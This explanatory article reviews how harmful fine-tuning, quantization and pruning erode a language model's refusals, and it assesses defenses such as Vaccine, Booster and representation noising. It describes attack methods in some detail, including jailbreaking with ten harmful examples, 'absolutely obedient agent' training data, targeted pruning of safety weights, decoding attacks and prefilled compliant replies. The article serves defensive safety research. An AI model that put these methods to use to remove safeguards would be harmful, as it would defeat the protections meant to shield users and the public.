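# Do defenses against harmful fine-tuning also keep a language model's refusals intact after compression?

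## How fine-tuning and compression change a safety-trained model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, a behavior researchers call refusal. Refusal depends largely on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so any change to the weights can also affect refusal.

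People who obtain a released model commonly alter its weights by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) or by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Compression mostly means quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) or pruning (setting some weights to zero). Harmful fine-tuning, which uses data that contains harmful examples, weakens or removes refusal. In response, researchers have designed fine-tuning defenses, training methods that a developer applies before release so that later harmful fine-tuning does less damage. Many users will then quantize or prune the defended model, but most of these methods were not designed for compression.

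### Training refusal in, and fine-tuning it out

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models that had only been pretrained refused 10–31% of harmful requests, while models with instruction tuning refused 37–75%. Instruction tuning trains the model on written examples of requests with good replies, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare the model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with seven billion weights used in many experiments on this subject, went through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

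Safety training seems to have a rather shallow effect. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, summarizes earlier findings that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. If someone forces an open model to start its reply with the first few words of a compliant answer, it will often complete that answer.

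Fine-tuning exploits this more thoroughly. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes a chosen set of answers as likely as possible:

minimize over Δθ: Σ −log p(answer | system prompt and request; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in gradient steps. At each step, the training program computes which way to move every weight to make the wanted answers more probable, and moves it a little. When those answers are harmful, very few steps are enough to weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs (passes through the data), in batches of ten, for a total of five gradient steps. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training set, and GPT-4 scored the answers for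 harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. With fifty training examples, it reached 80.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could fine-tune only through a paid service, training on ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than twenty cents.

Fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals without looking harmful. Ten conversations that taught Llama-2-7b-Chat to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, none containing toxic words, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 72.1%. One epoch on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers, raised it from 0.3% to 16.1%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that benign examples can compromise safety training in more recent models. The effect depends on the data and the settings. Huang,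 Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, report that a Llama-2 model fine-tuned only on movie-review sentiment hardly became more harmful, at a learning rate they had chosen partly for that reason. At the same rate, harmful data did make the model more harmful, and the effect grew with the number of training steps or the share of harmful examples. Accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a customer who checked only that would not have noticed the harm.

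### Quantization

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization rounds those weights to a coarser grid. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the basic rule, known as round-to-nearest. Take a group of weights, find the largest absolute value in it, and compute a step size s for N bits:

s = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Each weight then becomes the nearest multiple of the step:

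Q(w) = s · round(w / s)

Suppose the largest weight in the group by magnitude is −0.80 and N is 4. The step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. A weight of 0.37 is 3.7 steps from zero, which rounds to 4, so the quantized weight is 0.40. The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original, or +0.03. With 8 bits, the step shrinks to 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625. The same weight is now 59.2 steps from zero, which rounds to 59, so it becomes 0.36875, with an error of −0.00125. Four bits allow 16 different values per group, and eight bits allow 256. For weights within the grid's range, the error is never more than half a step, and Lin and colleagues put the average at a quarter of a step.

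W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, the usual arrangement for running a model on a laptop or phone. W4A4 also rounds the activations to 4 bits. This adds an error that depends on the prompt, so it isn't equivalent to a fixed change to the weights.

Plain rounding treats every weight alike. Better quantizers run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to see which rounding errors matter. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced one such quantizer, GPTQ, which works layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and calibration inputs X, it looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared change in the layer's output, ‖WX − ŴX‖². It rounds the columns of the matrix in order and, after each one, adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For the 175-billion-weight model OPT, it was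 8.34 at full precision, 10.54 after plain 4-bit rounding and 8.37 after GPTQ.

AWQ uses calibration data more sparingly. It measures the average size of the activations in each input channel, then multiplies the weights of the channels with the largest averages by a factor above one and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged before rounding but reduces the relative rounding error on those weights. A grid search over one exponent determines the strength of the scaling.

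Frantar and colleagues calibrated their compression method on 128 passages of random web text, and Lin and colleagues used a small sample of pretraining data. Neither method's objective includes a term for refusal, so the methods protect weights that matter for ordinary prose and protect those that matter mainly for declining harmful requests only by chance.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that small weights do little. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out that this can go wrong when inputs differ greatly in scale, as they do in large language models. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the norm of the input it multiplies, measured on calibration data:

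S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, whose inputs have norms 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight, 0.2. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by its input norm, giving scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so it deletes the 0.5 instead, which changes the unit's output less. Wanda compares scores within each output's row of weights and sets the lowest-scoring share of every row to zero. Removing half the weights from the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 lowered its average accuracy on seven standard tasks from 59.7% to 56.2% with Wanda and to 51.1% with magnitude pruning.

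### The same sum, with a different rule for the added term

All of these operations can be put in one form, W′ = W + ΔW. What differs is where ΔW comes from.

| Operation | The added change ΔW | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) | The attacker's examples, number of steps T and learning rate η; each g is the gradient of the loss on those examples |
| Quantization | Q(W) − W | The weights, the grid and any calibration data |
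| Pruning | −W_ij for each selected weight, 0 elsewhere | The weights, the scoring rule and the share to remove |

(The fine-tuning row shows plain gradient descent. Optimizers in common use rescale the gradients, but the changes still follow from them.)

The size of the weight change, ΔW, is a poor guide to what happens to refusal. An attacker who fine-tunes a model takes each step in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, and can take more steps or change the data if the model still refuses. Compression runs once and isn't optimized to produce harmful answers, but it may change nearly every weight. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) remarks that quantization alters the weights more than slight fine-tuning does. Five small gradient steps can still do more harm than a larger change from rounding, because they are aimed at producing harmful answers.

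Two properties are therefore worth measuring. Both are based on the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge.

*Fine-tuning resistance* is how well a model's refusals hold after a stated amount of harmful fine-tuning. The amount matters because a model that still refuses after training on ten harmful examples may comply after a hundred. Huang and colleagues use "resistance" in much the same way, to mean low harmfulness after sufficient fine-tuning steps. The original Llama-2-7b-Chat has very little resistance by this measure, since half the test requests succeed after five steps.

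*Compression robustness* is how little a model's refusal rate changes when someone quantizes or prunes it. It can't be interpreted without the refusal rate before compression, because a model that complied with every harmful request both before and after compression would be perfectly robust by this definition.

Both measurements also apply to unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. In that case, the knowledge should stay lost, and the equivalent of a harmful fine-tuning attack is relearning, which is fine-tuning that brings the knowledge back. A model can refuse to say something it still knows, so a result about refusal is weak evidence about unlearning, and vice versa.

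### Quantization can weaken refusal without any attack

Chen and colleagues measured refusal in quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. At 16 bits, the attack success rate on harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list, was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. For Llama, four quantization methods at four bit widths gave the following rates, in percent.

| Method | Also fine-tunes the model? | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
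|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT | Yes | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA | Yes | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

Refusals fell with fewer bits under every method, but three of the table's four rows combine rounding with training. AQLM adjusts the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with the rounding in place, and QLoRA trains a small set of additional weights alongside the quantized ones. The training data for this table were harmless chats, which Qi and colleagues had already shown can erode refusal on their own. The 8-bit and 4-bit results in those rows are nearly equal, which also suggests that rounding was not the main cause. An 8-bit step is one sixteenth of a 4-bit step, so if rounding did most of the damage, the 8-bit models should have been far safer. A further test amounted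 to harmful fine-tuning because it replaced the harmless chats with ten directly harmful examples, and the rates of harmful responses at 4 bits rose to between 71.2% and 85.3%.

AWQ is the cleaner test because it only rescales and rounds. Chen and colleagues also tested it under a decoding attack, in which the attacker varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. The paper compares the highest AWQ compliance rate under that attack, 42.4%, with the original model's 0.3%, which was measured without the attack. Under the same attack, the 16-bit Llama already complied with 18.2–29.8% of requests, depending on the setting. At matching settings, 4-bit AWQ added 4.5–17.3 percentage points for Llama and 5.7–7.5 for Gemma, which is a real loss but much smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

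Three other common formats, applied without a safety repair, gave 19.2% (LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method), 23.9% (NF4, 4-bit) and 35.2% (FP4, also 4-bit). The 8-bit figure is surprisingly high for such fine rounding, and it may not generalize. Kaya tested three newer, smaller models and found no significant shift at 8 bits, while at 4 bits two of them shifted in opposite directions. The Q-resafe results still show that a model can lose refusals through compression that nobody meant as an attack. The paper's repair method, also called Q-resafe, retrains mainly the weights that matter most for safety. It brought the 4-bit Llama down to 1.8%, which suggests that a model can still refuse at low precision.

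Ordinary quality checks may not detect a drop in refusals after compression. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions better than any other model tested at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on a medical safety test fell by 17.8%.

### Two pruning studies from 2024

Two early studies of pruning and refusal, both centered on Llama-2 chat models, reached opposite results. Together they showed that the effect of pruning depends heavily on which weights it removes.

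Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusal but for little else. They scored every weight twice by its size times the gradient of the loss, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then deleted the weights that ranked high on the refusal score but not on the ordinary one. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The remaining accuracy makes the result credible, because the judge counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so a model that produced only nonsense would also have scored high.

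This deletion deliberately targeted refusal, which no compression rule in normal use does. Deleting the weights with the *lowest* safety scores instead made the model slightly harder to attack. Random deletion noticeably weakened refusal and reduced accuracy to below 50% once a tenth of the weights were gone.

Wei and colleagues then tried to protect the model by freezing the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuning the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. With a hundred examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped much only with ten examples, where it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning can bypass the refusal mechanism without removing it. If so, an attacker doesn't have to change the weights whose deletion destroys refusal, and guarding those weights against either deletion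 or fine-tuning does little against the other.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that ordinary Wanda pruning, with no further training, can increase refusals. They tested 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing, and pruned the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Llama-2 Chat refused more often at 10% and 20% sparsity, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 improved somewhat, while Mistral Instruct v0.2, which refused least to begin with, did not. Failed attempts at a task still counted as successful jailbreaks, so the gain was not simply due to less competent answers. Hasan and colleagues attributed it to regularization, with pruned models less affected by the jailbreak's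 cover story. That may be right, but the effect was modest and limited to light pruning of models that already refused fairly well.

Compression can therefore lower refusal, leave it about the same, or raise it, whereas fine-tuning on harmful data reliably lowers it unless something prevents this. Fine-tuning defenses are meant to prevent it by preparing a model for the changes that an attacker's gradient steps produce. Does this preparation also keep refusals intact when rounding or pruning changes the model?

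## Vaccine and Booster: training against a simulated disturbance

Vaccine and Booster are fine-tuning defenses from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. At every step of safety training, both add a small simulated disturbance that works against refusal, so that the model learns to refuse despite it. Vaccine shifts the numbers that pass between the model's layers, while Booster shifts the weights, much as an attacker's first gradient step would. Neither disturbance simulates rounding or pruning, so any benefit under compression would be a side effect that depends on what each method shifts, in which direction and how far.

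Both methods assume a fine-tuning service, where a company trains a model to refuse and then fine-tunes it on data that customers upload. The company cannot filter out every harmful example. An attacker can choose the data but not the learning rate or the number of steps. Someone who downloads a model's weights can choose all three, which makes defense harder.

### Harmful embedding drift

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) studied how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states (here, the outputs of the attention layers). They trained Llama2-7B on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on movie-review sentiment with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. They ran the safety data through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured the distance between the two sets of hidden states. Both this distance and the model's loss on the safe answers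 grew with the share of harmful data. They named the change in hidden states harmful embedding drift.

The algebra is short. An attention layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the matrix, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW·x

and the last term is the drift. Huang and colleagues conjecture that drift breaks refusal because the shifted hidden states no longer carry the right information about the request. Their evidence is that drift, loss and harmful answers rise together, at roughly the same point in fine-tuning. That fits their explanation without proving it, since the weight change could cause all three separately. Rounding error also adds a ΔW, so it causes some drift too.

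### How Vaccine trains against drift

Vaccine adds artificial drift during safety training. Its objective is a min-max problem:

minimize over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; w, ε)

Here xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is its safe answer, and L is the model's loss on that answer. The vector ε = (ε₁, ε₂, …) holds one shift for each layer's output. The inner maximum picks the shifts, with total length at most ρ, that make the safe answer least likely. The outer minimum adjusts the weights w to keep the safe answer likely despite those shifts.

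Finding the true worst shift would require a search at every training step. Vaccine instead treats the loss as a straight line near the current hidden states, which gives the answer in closed form:

ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖(g₁, g₂, …)‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's hidden state. Every layer moves in the direction that raises the loss on safe answers fastest. The denominator covers all the layers together, so ρ is a single budget that they share. If a two-layer model had gradients of length 3 and 4, their combined length would be 5, and with ρ = 2 the layers would shift by 1.2 and 1.6.

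Each training step takes two trips forward and backward through the network:

1. The program runs a batch of safety data through the model and works backward to get each g_l, from which it computes the shifts.
2. It runs the same batch again with the shifts added, and works backward to get the gradient for the weights. The optimizer updates the weights with this second gradient.

The program then discards the shifts, so the released model has the same structure as a normally trained one. On Llama2-7B, each training step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37 and needed almost no extra memory.

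The computed direction was important, because training with random noise gave little resistance to harmful fine-tuning without a large loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues replaced the computed shifts with random Gaussian noise and tracked the harmful score, which is the attack success rate as judged by a moderation model. Mild noise left accuracy on the sentiment task at 93.8%, but the harmful score after the attack was 56.4%, no better than the 55.2% from ordinary safety training. Noise strong enough to lower the score to 37.2% also cut accuracy to 56.4%, close to guessing on a task with two possible answers. With computed shifts and ρ = 10, the score was 44.2% and accuracy was 89.0%. The experiment doesn't show how well a Vaccine-trained model tolerates random noise, which would be more relevant to compression.

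### Disturbing only some layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that shifting every layer can work less well than shifting only some. When they shifted only about the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after an attack was 14.6%, compared with 23.8% when they shifted all 32. They also found that the last ten layers had small gradients on harmful answers, and took this as a sign that those layers matter little for safety.

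Their method measures this gradient for each layer at regular intervals on a batch of harmful answers. If s_l is the length of layer l's gradient, the layer's chance of selection is

p_l = s_l / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

At each step, the program draws a few layers (eight by default) with these probabilities, then shifts and trains only those. This cut memory use from 34.25 to 23.45 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. The harmful answers affect only the choice of layers, and the direction of the shift still comes from the loss on safe answers, as in Vaccine.

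It isn't clear why this works better. The denominator in the shift formula now covers only the selected layers, so each gets a larger share of the budget ρ. The method also trains fewer layers at a time. Either change might explain some of the gain. The basic effect seems reproducible, since *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defenses, replicated one of the paper's results with its own implementation.

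### Booster simulates the attacker's step

Vaccine never uses harmful answers in its training loss. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, argue that safe answers alone may not prepare a model well enough, and they start from the attacker's side. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on harmful data alone and, separately, on sentiment data alone. Harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss, meaning the loss on harmful answers, even for examples the model had not seen. Sentiment data raised it slightly. A low harmful loss means that harmful answers have become likely, so Booster tries to slow the fall:

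minimize over w: f(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h(w − α·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

The first term, f, is the ordinary loss on safe answers, and h is the harmful loss. The bracket is the drop in h after one simulated attack step from the current weights, which is the progress an attacker would make in that step. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the step exactly α long, however steep the loss is. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

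A more obvious design would maximize the harmful loss after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues tried something similar, but the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives of h, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. Booster ignores that part, and the update becomes

w_new = w − η · [ ∇f(w) + λ · (∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)) ], where w′ = w − α·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

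Each step needs three forward and backward passes:

1. On a batch of safe answers, compute ∇f(w).
2. On a batch of harmful answers, compute ∇h(w).
3. Move the weights temporarily to w′ and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.

The program then combines the three gradients and updates the original weights.

A model with one weight is enough to follow a step by hand. Let the harmful loss be h(w) = w² and the safe-answer loss f(w) = (w − 3)², and start at w = 2. Use Booster's default settings, α = 0.1 and λ = 5, with a learning rate η of 0.1. The gradient of f is 2(2 − 3) = −2. The gradient of h is 2 × 2 = 4, and dividing it by its length leaves 1, so the simulated attack moves the weight to 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The harmful loss falls from 4 to 3.61 there, a drop of 0.39, and its gradient is 3.8. The combined gradient is

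−2 + 5 × (4 − 3.8) = −1

so the new weight is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. Without the penalty, it would have been 2.2. An attacker's next step from 2.1 would lower the harmful loss by 0.41, compared with 0.43 from 2.2. The harmful loss itself is also lower with Booster, at 4.41 instead of 4.84, which means that harmful answers are somewhat *more* likely. In this example, safety training moves the weight uphill on the harmful loss, where the slope gets steeper, and the penalty holds it back.

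Something similar happened in the real model. During 10,000 steps of safety training, the ordinary method raised Llama2-7B's harmful loss from about 1.6 to 3.92. With Booster, the loss reached only 1.74, and it then fell slowly during the attack. Huang and colleagues describe the low loss at the start of the attack as strange and suggest that the penalty changes how learning safe answers affects the harmful ones.

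*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows with a first-order approximation that, for a small α, the drop in harmful loss after one normalized step is about α‖∇h(w)‖. In the example, that gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.40, close to the actual 0.39. Booster penalizes this drop, so it favors weights where the harmful loss is flat. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal of flattening the harmful loss, and its update becomes the same as Booster's when the weight on the penalty is constant. In a bowl like w², the slope is small only near the bottom, but a network's loss can also be flat on high plateaus, where harmful answers are unlikely and a gradient step does little to change that.

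Vaccine and Booster thus protect different losses:

| Method | What training disturbs | Direction | Size | What training protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Hidden states in every layer | Raises the loss on safe answers fastest | Total length ρ across all layers | Loss on safe answers should stay low |
| Targeted Vaccine | Hidden states in a few selected layers | Same as Vaccine | Total length ρ across the selected layers | Same as Vaccine |
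| Booster | Weights | Lowers the loss on harmful answers fastest | Length α, 0.1 by default | Loss on harmful answers should not fall much |

In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The simulated attack step changed only those matrices, whereas quantizing the finished model would round nearly all of its weights.

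### How much protection the methods give

All three papers ran the same kind of main test in 2024. They gave Llama2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 90% from a movie-review sentiment dataset and 10% from the harmful part of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The harmful scores afterward, in percent, were as follows.

| Paper | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | The paper's newer method |
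|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine* | 55.2 | 48.2 | – |
| *Targeted Vaccine* | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| *Booster* | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |

Vaccine lowers the harmful score by five to seven points in each paper. The original test is hard to interpret because the models were not very safe to begin with. After fine-tuning on sentiment data with no harmful examples, the ordinary model scored 48.6% and the Vaccine model 42.4%. A model with no safety training scored only 34.2% in the same condition, apparently because it had learned to answer everything in a single word. The harmful score counts unsafe answers and does not distinguish refusals from useless replies. In the two later papers, the ordinary model scored about 1% after clean fine-tuning, so the rise under attack is a better measure of lost refusals.

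Booster's advantage also held on newer models. On Gemma2-9B, the score after the attack was 64.3% with ordinary training, 45.0% with Vaccine and 11.2% with Booster. But the customer's task made a large difference. When Huang and colleagues mixed the harmful examples into AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Booster scored 36.7%, only slightly better than ordinary training at 40.7%, and Vaccine was slightly worse at 43.4%. The protection may have been weaker because general instructions look more like harmful requests and answers than sentiment labels do.

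Booster also weakened with more fine-tuning. With the share of harmful data still at 10%, its score rose from 3.8% after 500 fine-tuning examples to 50.9% after 2,500, or about 5,000 gradient steps. Ordinary training reached 75.3%. *Antibody* cautions that the safety training in defenses of this type is fixed before release and can't adapt to an attacker who uses many steps or a high learning rate. The harmful examples in Booster's training also came from the same source as the attacker's, though the examples differed. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically tested these methods against harmful data from other sources.

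The size of the disturbance needs careful tuning. In Booster's tests, a simulated step of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 4.7%, and the default of 0.1 gave 8.3%. At 0.5 the score was 72.4%, more than twice that of ordinary training. Good settings also vary between experiments. For their comparison, Huang and colleagues chose ρ = 5 for Vaccine. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used both methods as baselines and, after a separate search, chose ρ = 20 for Vaccine, with α = 0.02 and λ = 10 for Booster. It would be risky to infer from these numbers that a model tolerates a disturbance of a given size in general.

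### Safe under greedy decoding, unsafe under sampling

In 2026, *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* reported that a Booster-trained model can look safe under greedy decoding after a harmful fine-tuning attack but be unsafe under sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling, which deployed chat models usually use, draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

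Suppose the attack lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 95% to 55% and raises the probability of a compliant answer's first token to 40%. Greedy decoding still produces the refusal every time, but sampling starts a compliant answer in two cases out of five, and the model will often complete it. The paper's term for this movement of probability is "compliant leakage". Booster's penalty doesn't capture it, because the penalty is computed from a single simulated step, while the leakage builds up over the whole attack.

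Booster's low harmful loss fits this finding. If that loss is the usual average per token, a value of 1.74 means the model gives each token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 2% after ordinary safety training. Most of those tokens come after a harmful answer has begun, so 18% is not the rate at which the model complies. But compliant text is still fairly likely even before an attack, so the attack may not need to change the model much.

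The paper's remedy penalizes the leakage throughout the attacker's fine-tuning. This can work for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, but it doesn't protect downloaded weights, because an attacker would leave the penalty out. The finding also matters for measuring robustness to compression, because a test with greedy decoding could miss the same kind of shift after quantization.

### Combining the two methods

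Since Vaccine disturbs hidden states and Booster disturbs weights, one training step can include both. The Booster paper already contains such a combination. It replaces the ordinary safety loss f with Vaccine's loss under the worst shift and keeps Booster's penalty:

minimize over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f_ε(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h(w − α·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

This takes four passes per step, two on safe answers and two on harmful ones. With only 500 safety examples for training, the average harmful score over five attack sizes was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for the two together. The combination had the lowest score at every attack size, but its score was still 68.7% after the largest attack.

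In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar combination, VaccineBooster, and measured refusals separately from harmful content. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples and no benign data, then sampled answers to ten harmful requests. All the models had refused every request before this attack. After it, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or a word such as "illegal".

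| Method | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

On these figures, the combined method produces the least harmful text but refuses least often. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing hidden states mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves explicit refusals. They caution that the gap between 50% and 20% is three answers out of ten and isn't statistically significant. When they retrained the combined model with identical settings, it refused 40% of the time.

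Akram and colleagues may also have set Booster's penalty too low to have much effect. They used a weight of λ = 0.001, while the default is 5. In the original Booster tests, even λ = 0.1, a weight 100 times larger than theirs, left the harmful score at 25.6%. The "Booster only" model could therefore be close to one with ordinary safety training, and the experiment had no undefended model to compare it with. The larger results in the Booster paper are better evidence that the two methods add to each other, though only modestly.

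### No tests on compressed models

The experiments in the Vaccine, Booster and VaccineBooster papers include no quantized or pruned models, and neither do the main experiments in *Targeted Vaccine*. The Vaccine paper mentions quantization and pruning as ways to make training more efficient. The Booster paper mentions quantization and sparse training only as possible tools for extending the method to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. All the harmful scores in these papers therefore measure resistance to fine-tuning, and they track whether a model gives harmful answers, not whether it has lost harmful knowledge. The papers don't measure whether a Vaccine-trained or Booster-trained model keeps its refusals at 4 bits better or worse than an ordinary one.

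## Representation noising and circuit breakers: disrupting harmful internal states

Representation noising and circuit breakers try to disrupt the internal states that a model uses to write harmful text. Vaccine and Booster leave the model able to write such text and try to keep it refusing after an attack. Representation noising is a defense against harmful fine-tuning. Circuit breakers are a defense against jailbreaks, and researchers tested them against fine-tuning only later.

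### Why target hidden representations?

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7b-Chat. These lists are the model's hidden representations of the text. Each layer computes its lists from the previous layer's, and the last layer's lists determine which token the model is likely to write next.

Ordinary safety training compares only the model's replies with the desired ones, so it can succeed by making a refusal the most likely opening while leaving intact the representations that would support a harmful answer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, build on earlier evidence that this usually happens, and argue that fine-tuning brings harmful behavior back so quickly because these representations remain. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*,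 make a similar argument about jailbreaks. Many different prompts can get past a refusal, but the model must still pass through harmful internal states to write the answer, so a defense that disrupts those states doesn't have to anticipate the prompt.

### The three terms of representation noising

Representation noising assumes that the attacker has the weights and that the developer can do nothing after release. This is a harder setting than the fine-tuning service for which Vaccine and Booster were built. The developer starts with a model that already refuses and trains it further on this loss:

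L = L_safe + b · L_noise − a · log L_harm

L_safe is the ordinary loss on safe answers and preserves the model's existing behavior. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise, so lowering it makes them look more like noise. L_harm is the loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which makes harmful answers less likely. The logarithm keeps this term from growing large enough to dominate the others. The names of the two weights are swapped between the paper's formula and its algorithm. Its tests of different settings treat the noise weight b as 0.001 and the other weight, a, as 1.

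For L_noise, Rosati and colleagues use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. The program draws a sample of noise n, takes a sample of harmful representations r, and compares them through a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

distance² = average k(r, r′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 · average k(r, n)

If the harmful representations form a tight cluster far from the noise, the first average is near 1 and the last is near 0, so the distance is large. If the two samples are thoroughly mixed, all three averages are about equal, so the terms cancel.

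The training data are 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each with one harmful and one safe answer. A training step runs as follows:

1. The program computes L_safe on a batch of safe answers.
2. It runs the harmful answers to the same questions through the model and masks out the tokens that the two versions share, mainly the question. The model still has to understand a harmful question in order to refuse it.
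3. At every layer, it measures the distance from noise. It also applies the model's output head, the part that turns the last layer's numbers into token probabilities, to that layer's representations and computes the loss on the harmful answer.
4. It averages both quantities over the layers, combines the three terms and updates the weights.

The argument for noise comes from information theory. If the representations of harmful text have the same distribution whatever the text is, they carry no information about it, and later layers can't recover any. Raising the loss on harmful text alone doesn't necessarily remove this information, because a model can assign a low probability to an answer while its earlier layers still represent it well.

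Rosati and colleagues also offer a theorem about how hard the attacker's path through weight space will be. In their simplified formula, a path is harder where the harmful loss is steep. Booster relies on almost the opposite reasoning, flattening the harmful loss so that each attack step reduces it only slightly. The proof assumes that a higher loss brings a larger gradient, but a loss can be both high and flat. The formula also leaves out a term that depends on curvature. The theorem is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee, and it gives no reason to expect flatness around the released weights.

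### Why the change should reach every layer

If a defense changed only the last few layers, usable harmful representations would remain just below them, and an attacker would have to repair only those last few layers. Rosati and colleagues compared representation noising with a simpler defense that only raises the loss on harmful text at the output. The simpler defense lowered the probability of harmful tokens mostly near the last layer, while representation noising lowered it fairly evenly throughout the network.

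They then tested the idea by freezing parts of the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-Chat during defense training. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1, as the average probability that a trained classifier gives to an answer being harmful. After an attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, the defended model scored 0.12 with no layers frozen and 0.13 with layers 20–31 frozen. It scored 0.55 with layers 10–20 frozen and 0.73 with layers 0–10 frozen, about the same as a model with no defense (0.74).

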